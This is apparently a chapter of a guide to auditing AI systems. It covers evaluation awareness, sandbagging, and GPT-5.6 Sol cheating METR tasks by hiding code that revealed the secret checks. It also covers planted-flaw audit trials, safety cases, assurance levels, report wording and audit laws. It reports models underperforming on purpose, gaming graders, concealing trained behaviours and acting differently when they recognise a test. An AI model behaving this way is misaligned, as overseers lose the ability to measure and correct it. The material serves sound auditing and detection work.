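Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and testers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in 2025 for an experimental training run that was part of developing OpenAI's o3. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's work, Marius Hobbhahn says the share rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it.

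In a follow-up published in March 2026, OpenAI reported that the rise came before any safety training, in a training run that included no alignment tests (tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends). Nobody had therefore trained the model on the situations it came to recognise. On tests of ability, the share of runs that mentioned an alignment test stayed at zero, but reasoning about graders, rewards and monitoring in general became more common on both ability and alignment tests.

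Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are higher. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the model's system card gives the share as 20% early in training and 80% later. The two companies used different tests and graders, so the figures don't show that one model was four times as aware as the other.

In 2026, models' awareness of being tested began to prevent assessments. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that February, according to its *A Science of Scheming*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for the reason, which was that the model mentioned being tested so often that the outside evaluator considered its own results unreliable. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen.

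Models can probably recognise tests more often than their answers show. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, which differed only in whether they described a real user or a test, to build a simple detector that reads a model's activations. At the best layer of each of the six open models they examined, the detector separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the detector's score for a question hardly predicted whether the answer would mention a test. However, the test questions differed from the conversations in topic and style, which may have helped the detector.

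Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use by questioning them directly. They gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests in practice, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. The scores are an upper limit only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

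### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior comes from the work on o3. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers removed the passages about being tested from the model's written reasoning and let it continue. The model then took covert actions, such as hiding what it had done, more often. When the researchers inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, it took covert actions less often. The effect was clear but partial, and Hobbhahn suggests that the model may still have partly recognized the test after the visible passages were deleted.

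Anthropic got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the model's activations. When its researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. An auditor therefore shouldn't dismiss a good result just because the model said it was being tested, but should check whether awareness of being tested changes this behaviour in this model.

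Test awareness could matter a great deal if it affects behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and never oversteps its permissions in those, but does so in 5% of runs that it doesn't recognise as tests. Testers will then see it overstep in 0.25% of runs, and there is about a 47% chance that they will see no overstepping in 300 runs. If they see none, the rule of three would put the highest plausible rate at 1%, although the rate in real use might be 5%.

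Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that recognises a simulation may treat its actions as harmless. This explanation is not reassuring if the model can mistake a real setting for a simulation. Anthropic's models kept writing that they were in a simulation while they attacked real companies.

Training can make the evidence harder to interpret. In an OpenAI scenario that tempts a model to falsify safety logs, o3 falsified them in 95.2% of runs late in the experimental training, and its reasoning discussed graders or monitoring in 54.9% of runs. The released model's rates were 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down the reasoning that testers were counting. OpenAI says it is still working on a way to tell which happened.

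### Signs of sandbagging

OpenAI and Apollo also tested o3 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They gave it questions along with information that a score above a threshold would prevent its release. The released o3 sandbagged in 10.8% of runs, compared with 1.7% for a version from late in the experimental training. Apollo separately reported in September 2025 that a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sandbagged.

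The o3 test includes a useful control, a second version in which a score *below* the threshold would prevent release. Reasoning about being evaluated grew over training only in the first version, where a low score helped the model. Any auditor can copy this design, because it needs no access to the model's internals. If the same model scores lower on the same questions when a high score has bad consequences for it, its ordinary score isn't a reliable measure of its ability.

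### One model with three results

A model can also distort a test by cheating, and the result then depends largely on the tester's scoring rule. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

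METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret checks. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

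| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may just have taken an easier route. Counting it as success credits the model with skill it didn't show. Dropping the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so the two larger figures also depend on extrapolating well beyond the data.

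METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test did little to support it.

Auditors should choose the scoring rule before the first run and also publish the results under the alternative rules. If the results differ greatly, the best remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. NIST gives a sensible test for which solutions to exclude. A solution undermines the measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the instructions prohibited it. Whether the model broke a rule it was given is a separate question about its conduct.

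METR found the obvious cheating slightly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR warned that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Apollo raised the same concern in July 2026 and reported that the training used for commercial models makes them more inclined to pursue whatever they believe a grader rewards. This is another reason to be cautious about GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's own test of overstepping.

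### Planting faults to count the misses

An auditor who finds nothing in a real product can't tell whether there was anything to find. In a planted-flaw trial, the organisers put a known fault in a model and count how often auditors find it.

In an early trial, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how people or programs scored its answers. Three teams found the objective, and the only team without access to the model's internals did not (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). This is only weak evidence that access helps, because if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was this one.

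Taylor and colleagues, mostly from AISI, set a harder problem in which auditors received five models, two of them sandbagging, and had to estimate the probability that each was sandbagging. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, they had 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The organisers counted a verdict as correct if the auditors gave a probability of at least 90% for a sandbagging model, or at most 50% for one that wasn't sandbagging.

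| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Faultless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Faultless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Faultless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have done slightly better on average. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Their one correct verdict in that phase, on Oak, was partly luck, since they were most suspicious of it on reasoning puzzles, where it wasn't sandbagging. The rules rewarded extreme probabilities, so the auditors were probably less confident than the table suggests.

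The auditors missed Cedar because its wrong answers looked just like those of a weaker model. Their false alarms mostly came from harmless oddities that the organisers had added, such as switching languages halfway through an answer. Yew was a false alarm with no such oddity. It was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had for comparison, padded to look larger, and they became suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

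Two methods worked to some extent. Detectors that read activations for signs of deception gave Cedar consistently high scores, but the auditors didn't trust them, partly because Baobab's habitual double negatives also set them off. Training on a single correct example then revealed Cedar's hidden ability. Later analysis showed that this training would have exposed Oak too, but the auditors had run out of time to try it on the hacking tasks.

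Training removed the underperformance much more reliably than it identified the sandbagging models, because some models that were not sandbagging also improved. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on examples of the test task before measuring its ability, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is good advice for anyone who needs to know what a model can do, but a regulator would still not know whether someone had tried to hide the model's ability.

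### AuditBench

Trials with human auditors are expensive, and they can't be repeated with auditors who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models to be less likely to admit these behaviours. In each run, the agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

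| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many passages of text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the target to write the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
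| Chat, plus adjusting the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and they seem to have worked because the helper model tried many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never used it. Elicitation therefore depends on the auditor's skill as well as the tool.

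A prompting tool that makes a model write the user's side of a conversation can reveal behaviour that chatting with the model misses. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent seldom discovered this by chatting. When it used the tool, the target wrote messages from users who mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

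White-box tools sometimes helped the agent on the easier models but tended to hurt its performance on the harder ones. In one run, a tool that labels patterns in the activations pointed to programming competitions, close to the hidden behaviour (writing code that passes known tests without solving the problem), but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed it. Since the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, this is better evidence of how that agent used the tools than of what a human specialist could do with them.

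How the developers trained the behaviour into the models affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The average was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to admit it. For that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

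The scoring also favored the agent, which knew that every model contained something hidden, could make ten guesses, and was not penalized for wrong ones. In a real audit, a client would soon start ignoring an auditor who reported ten suspicions if nine were false.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults are probably easier to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of its internals, whereas a fault that arises over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely. A model trained to underperform follows a fixed rule, so one correct example may be enough to undo it, but a model that underperformed to pursue its own aim might adapt to the auditors' methods. Auditors in a trial also know to look for a fault.

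But planted faults may also be harder to find than faults a model develops on its own. Cedar and Oak had underperformance built in, so they did not need to reason about it. A current model that sandbags on its own initiative would probably have to work out when and how to do it, and might write that reasoning down. The organisers also chose the models and tasks to defeat the auditors. In a practice round with simpler models, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

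The known natural cases, such as o3's deliberate failures and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, were fairly easy to see. That is weak evidence that natural faults are easy to find, because the known cases leave out any faults that nobody has found.

The percentages from these trials are therefore poor estimates of how many faults an audit of a commercial model would miss. The comparisons between methods are more useful, although the AuditBench results suggest that even the ranking of methods can reverse from one type of model to another. The trials show that competent people with weeks of working time can confidently approve the wrong model, so an audit that finds no faults does not prove that a model has none.

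### What an auditor can do

The first step is to make the test harder to recognise and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose the pharmacy's agent from the red-team example gets emails from "Customer A" about an order worth exactly $100. The tester can write a second version with ordinary names, typing errors and amounts that aren't round, and run both. If the agent behaves much better in the artificial version, its good behaviour there isn't reliable evidence of how it behaves in real use. Similar behaviour in both is reassuring only if the second version looks more natural to the model, so the tester should ask the model, in a separate session, which records look like tests.

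Realistic tests are hard to build, partly because models can be wrong about the world. Hobbhahn says that o4-mini rejected the premise that a model called o4 existed, so his team had to change the whole setup of a scenario about its successor until the model treated it as plausible. His larger worry is that any attempt to reduce test awareness may only make it less visible. An auditor with white-box access can also suppress the activations linked to recognising a test and see whether behaviour changes, as Anthropic did. Detectors trained to spot lies may also help, though Goyal and colleagues found that they did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data.

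Records of real use are the best source of realistic material. OpenAI researchers have described a method that takes a real conversation, removes the model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement, which the auditor grades. Users must have agreed to this use of their conversations, or the developer must run the test itself and show the auditor the results. The method covers only situations that have already come up. Li and colleagues also found that the original model's style still shows in a conversation after several of its replies have been replaced, and they recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested.

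Real use can also show whether a model often reasons about being tested when it is not. When OpenAI checked samples of its own traffic, it confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations with its internal coding tool and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. If a model mentions graders or oversight in 20% of test runs but almost never in real use, it can probably tell that it is being tested.

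Auditors should also record their elicitation effort: the hours, the number of prompts and attempts, the tools, whether the safeguards were off, and whether they trained the model. A plot of the best score against hours spent is especially useful. If the score was still rising when time ran out, the auditor should report it as a minimum for the model's ability. If the score was flat for the last third of the time, a claim that the model can't do more is easier to defend, though a sandbagging model could produce the same flat line.

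Finally, the auditor should list what the work did not rule out. For a test that found no unauthorised actions, the list might read: "The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 12% of runs. We could not read its activations. We did not train it on examples of the task. We have not ruled out that it behaves differently when it doesn't recognise a test." If these limitations undermine the whole conclusion, the auditor should not give one, as Apollo decided with Claude Opus 4.6.

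## How to state the result and how long it holds

An auditor with enough evidence for a conclusion still has to word it so that readers don't read more into it than the evidence supports. Most readers will never see the test records, so the report has to include whatever they need to judge the conclusion.

### What belongs in the report

| Part | What the auditor writes | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
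| Claim | The exact statement under test and who made it | The vendor uses a narrow result to support a broad slogan |
| System version | Build, settings, filters and connected tools | Buyers assume that the result covers a newer or cheaper product |
| Criteria | Measure, threshold and the date the parties agreed them | Someone moves the pass mark after seeing the data |
| Access | What the developer provided, what it refused and why | Readers take "found nothing" to mean "looked everywhere" |
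| Tests | Methods, hours, number of attempts and testers' skills | An afternoon's work passes for a month's |
| Results | Counts, intervals and results under other scoring rules | A lucky sample looks like a firm finding |
| Not tested | Every exclusion, with the reason | Silence about a language or product looks like approval |
| Payment | Who chose and paid the auditor, and other business between them | Readers can't allow for a conflict of interest |
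| Redactions | Who removed what kind of material, and whether that affects the conclusion | The missing paragraph was the important one |
| Expiry | The changes that end the conclusion, and a final date | An old report sells a new system |

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist that covers many of the same points. It has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them (which the checklist calls integrity), and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, auditors should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations. The checklist includes questions that auditors seldom answer unprompted, such as whether they had enough time. It concentrates on the context of an evaluation, so auditors who use it should also state the claim and its pass mark.

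Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) under each heading. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports gave any detail about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired for comparison with the model rather than about the auditors. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete.

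These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. An evaluator would get full marks for review by disclosing that nobody had reviewed the report and explaining why. The newest report in the sample dates from February 2025, and some evaluators have since disclosed much more, as METR did about its publication terms. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a completed card is hard to verify and that filling one in takes time small auditors may not have.

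In interviews, experts said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level, so the main limits of an evaluation belong in its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators, and letting the company publish a summary if the auditor attests that the summary is fair.

### A conclusion that overclaims, and a corrected one

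Suppose that a bank has a chatbot for questions about accounts and loans. The bank claims that at most 3% of the answers are wrong, and that the chatbot never reveals one customer's details to another. A careless auditor might write:

> We certify that the bank's chatbot is accurate and secure. It answered 98.5% of questions correctly, and our red team could not make it reveal customer data. Customers can use it with confidence.

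A better version, based on the same work, would be:

> The bank claims that at most 3% of its chatbot's answers about accounts and loans are wrong. In our opinion, this was true of build 7.3 on the English website from June to August 2026. We drew 600 questions at random from that period, and two advisers who don't work for the bank found 9 wrong answers (1.5%, 95% interval 0.8% to 2.8%). Six of the 9 understated the cost of a loan. We give no opinion on the claim that the chatbot never reveals one customer's details to another. Four testers with ordinary accounts tried for 80 hours in total to make it do so and failed, but the bank would not let us examine the software that looks up accounts. We did not test the Spanish version or the phone app. The bank chose us and paid us a fixed fee. At its request, we removed a paragraph on fraud controls from the public report, but that paragraph does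 not affect our conclusion. The conclusion lapses when the bank changes the model, its instructions or the software connected to it, and on 30 June 2027 at the latest.

"Certify" suggests a certificate from an authorised body, and this isn't one. "Accurate and secure" combines two claims that rest on very different evidence, so the corrected version separates them.

The corrected statement gives the error rate with a count, an interval, a version and a period. The top of the interval is below 3%, so the claim would pass even if the parties had agreed that the whole interval must meet the threshold. The statement also describes the errors, because a wrong answer can lead a customer to borrow too much even when 98.5% of answers are right.

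The sentence about the red team now states only the effort made and gives no opinion. Eighty hours without a successful attack is weak support for "never", and the bank withheld the component most likely to leak. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The bank may have a good security reason, but readers should know that it refused.

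"Customers can use it with confidence" is advice about every use of the chatbot, but the tests covered only one language on one website. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to make sure that test results are very informative beyond the specific settings tested.

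The corrected version is several times longer, and the bank's marketing staff will want to quote only its second sentence. The auditor's contract can require any quotation to include the exclusions and expiry terms, or a link to them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

To compare two audits, a reader also needs to know how much each auditor relied on the company's unverified statements. Accountants express this as limited or reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for developers of the most advanced AI, though their cost estimates are very uncertain.

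| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks: several versions through a programming interface, with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 | In use |
| 2, moderate | Months of grey-box access to the main systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, and interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 |
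| 3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous access for several separate teams, with unannounced inspections and checks for tampering with the hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade detection | Several million dollars a year | Not feasible, possibly late 2027 |

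The level indicates confidence in the conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at level 4 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Level 1 was the highest level reached in practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They recommend it as the minimum for advanced AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. No completed level 2 audit seems to be public yet. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI have some features of level 2, such as months of work and interviews with staff, so they may lead to one.

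The main weakness of an audit at a low level is the risk of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means examining one part correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor may approve a company's flagship product without examining an internal model that has wider permissions. Components may be safe separately but dangerous in combination. The public service may be well defended while thieves can reach the weights through a poorly protected research system. An auditor at level 1 can rule out only a few such errors.

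A numbered assurance level may make a thin audit look official. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that government certification did not stop the rating agencies, which the banks paid, from overrating bundles of loans before the 2008 crash. Scholl is criticising a plan for government-licensed verifiers from the non-profit Fathom, not the assurance levels, but the argument also applies to any grade that the client pays for. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that current approaches to auditing AI can be actively harmful, and that internal audits easily become "safety-washing".

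Brundage and colleagues concede that level 1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they count it because it provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's assessment of itself. They also want an oversight body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage shares part of the critics' worry and warns against auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make money. AVERI, the non-profit he co-founded to promote AI audits, lists Fathom among its funders, though no single donor provides most of its money.

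The reply is partly convincing. Without levels, a three-week test and a three-year investigation would both be called audits, and the less thorough one would benefit more from the confusion. But the levels help only readers who know what they mean, and until an oversight body exists, nothing stops an auditor from claiming too high a level. An auditor should therefore state the level and what they took on trust in the same sentence, for example: "This is a level 1 audit, and we relied on the company's own account of how it trained the model."

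### Safety cases and how to attack them

From level 2 upwards, auditors should examine the company's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from engineering fields where failures can kill people. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why the results make the system acceptable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the three arguments that safety cases for advanced AI typically use. The table applies them to an invented claim that releasing a model won't lead to serious cyberattacks.

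| Argument | Typical evidence | How an auditor attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model can't do it | Low scores on hacking tests | Give the model better tools, more attempts and training on examples, and see whether the score rises |
| Control: safeguards would stop it | Filters that blocked the red team | Look for a route without the filters, such as a partner's product, an internal version or stolen weights |
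| Alignment: the model wouldn't try | Good conduct in simulations | Check whether the model recognised the simulations and behaves differently when it doesn't |

The auditor starts by writing the argument out as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the smaller claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. At each link, the auditor asks whether the lower statement could be true and the upper one false. For example, a model could fail 50 hacking tasks and still be able to hack, if the testers gave it ten minutes per task. Then the auditor looks for dangers that the developer never listed, which are missing branches of the tree.

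Arguments that combine several safeguards need particular care because the safeguards may fail on the same requests. Suppose the model complies with 10% of a certain kind of dangerous request, and a separate filter misses 5% of them. If the two fail independently, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of requests get through. If the oddly worded requests that fool the filter all fool the model too, the figure is 5%. A developer who has tested the safeguards separately can't tell which figure is right, so the auditor should run the same requests through both.

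Evidence can overlap in the same way. In a post on developers' alignment assessments, Redwood Research argues that evaluation awareness, weak elicitation and possible sandbagging affect many of the tests, so combining their results adds little assurance.

### Following a policy, or having a good one

Some auditors check a company's safety policy instead of its product. In a procedural review, they check whether the company did what its policy requires. In a substantive review, they check whether the policy would keep the risk acceptably low if everyone followed it. If a policy requires a hacking test before every release, and the company has records of running one each time, the company passes the procedural review. But if the test consists of 20 easy questions, the policy should fail the substantive review.

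A procedural review also depends on how definite the policy is. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. A company that "may consider" a pause complies with its policy whether or not it pauses, so an auditor cannot test compliance with that commitment.

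The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. Some frameworks also weakened over time without a clear explanation. An auditor should therefore compare the current policy with earlier versions, because a company can pass a procedural review by lowering its own standard first.

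Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each company against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice, but they note that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. An auditor who checks only procedural compliance should add a statement such as "We checked whether the company followed its policy. We did not assess whether the policy is adequate."

### When a conclusion lapses

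Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion should hold only while its stated conditions do. When something material changes, the auditor flags or downgrades it until someone has reviewed the change. They match the frequency of checks to how fast each thing moves:

- once or twice a year for slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions
- after each release, training run or serious incident
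- continuously, by automated means, for the behaviour of a live product

There is still no agreement on how much a system must change before an audit's conclusion no longer holds. If every small edit voids the conclusion, an audit of a chatbot that changes weekly will expire within a week. If the vendor decides which edits matter, it will probably count very few. A reasonable compromise is to list the changes that always void the conclusion and rerun a small fixed test after any other change.

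Small tests miss a lot, however. Suppose the bank's auditor checks 100 random answers a month and raises the alarm at five errors. If the error rate stays at 1.5%, the check will raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate jumps to 5%, the check has a 56% chance of catching it in the first month and an 81% chance by the end of the second. An update that everyone thought was harmless could therefore cause a few months of bad loan advice before the check catches it.

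A conclusion can also expire when the software hasn't changed. The bank's chatbot may start giving wrong loan costs because interest rates have changed. A new jailbreak can invalidate a claim about resistance to attack overnight, which is a good reason for such claims to expire sooner than claims about ordinary accuracy. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so an old test may have been too easy even for the model it was written for.

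### Repairs, re-tests and reports from users

Patricia Paskov, who directs standards at AVERI, told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing and fixing before a developer decides whether to release a system. Companies can often fix what auditors find before the report comes out. This is good for users, but it makes the product look better in the report than it was when the auditors tested it. The auditor should list the faults that were found and fixed, the re-test results, and any objections from the company.

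Repairing a system can invalidate the audit's conclusion. If the bank rewrites the chatbot's instructions to correct the six understated loan costs, the chatbot is no longer build 7.3, and the new instructions may have caused errors elsewhere. The auditor should repeat the six questions, test a new random sample, and publish the results as a dated addition to the report. If the company won't pay for a re-test, the auditor should withdraw the conclusion publicly. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that would show each company's recent audit conclusions and update them as things change.

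Users and outside researchers will find faults that the auditor missed. Longpre and colleagues define a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to harm, and an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. "Flaw" is their broadest term and covers both malicious and accidental problems. A weakness that could let the bank's chatbot show a customer a stranger's balance is a hazard, and it leads to an incident when a customer sees that balance. The bank should drop the claim "never reveals" as soon as one such incident is verified. A cluster of wrong answers about loans is a reason to re-test the 3% claim early.

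A lack of reports is weak evidence that a system has no flaws, because reporting them is awkward. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know which reporting channels existed. Of the 12 channels they compared, three let people report anonymously, and one form had 53 fields. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and shows further questions only if they are relevant to the type of flaw. It also lets people download the finished report and send it themselves.

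Auditors can also make it easier to report problems. Only five of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined gave the public a way to submit feedback or corrections. An audit report should name a contact. The contract should also require the company to forward relevant complaints to the auditor for as long as the conclusion stands, because most customers will complain to the company and very few will have heard of its auditor.

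## What laws and agreements require

Contract terms about complaints and re-tests help only if a company agrees to an audit. A few legislatures now require audits, and others regulate auditors. The table lists the main regimes as of early December 2026. An IVO is an independent verification organisation, the American term for an officially approved AI auditor. A notified body is an inspection organisation that an EU country has authorised. "Operations" are the calculations a developer uses to train a model, and lawmakers treat their number as a rough guide to how capable the model is.

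| Regime | Who faces a check | Who does it | Criteria | What the public sees | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that rely on automated hiring or promotion tools | Independent auditor | The city's impact ratio formula, with no pass mark | Summary of results | Up to $500 for a first breach and $1,500 for later ones, counted daily | July 2023 |
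| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Providers of the systems | Usually the provider itself | The Act's rules on data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight | Entry in an EU database, for most uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, regulated products such as medical devices | Makers of products that already need outside inspection | Notified body | The same rules, alongside product safety law | Varies by product | As above | 2 August 2028 |
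| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | The developer's own risk framework, within the code's terms | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | None in the code, but the Act allows fines of up to 3% or €15 million | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Independent audit firm | The Act's duties and any codes the platform has joined | Audit report, with redactions | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | First reports in late 2024 |
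| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Independent third party | Model risks and mitigations, under accepted auditing standards | High-level summary | Civil penalties | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors, some also IVOs | The state law that the audit concerns | Registry of auditors | Auditors can lose their registration | Registry in 2027, compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
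| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Outside auditor or evaluator | None specified | Nothing required | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Large developers, with more checks for very large ones | Third-party auditor, plus a licensed IVO for the very large | The developer's own framework, plus its adequacy for the very large | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per breach per day | About a year after enactment |

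### New York City's record

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, so it has the longest record of any law written for AI audits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters see a score and also read the CVs can decide that the law doesn't apply. The employer doesn't have to publish that decision, and outsiders can't easily check it.

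The law also gives employers an incentive not to publish their impact ratios, because a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of $500 for the first day and up to $1,500 for each later day. The total could exceed half a million dollars in a year, but the employer is fined only if the city notices the violation.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well New York City enforces its law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They had to interpret the same loose definition as the department, so some of the 17 may not be violations.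 Even if only half are, the department missed most of them.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in the law's first two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about automated hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. Complaints are also a poor way to enforce this law because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and even more rarely know how it treated everyone else.

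### The European Union's two systems

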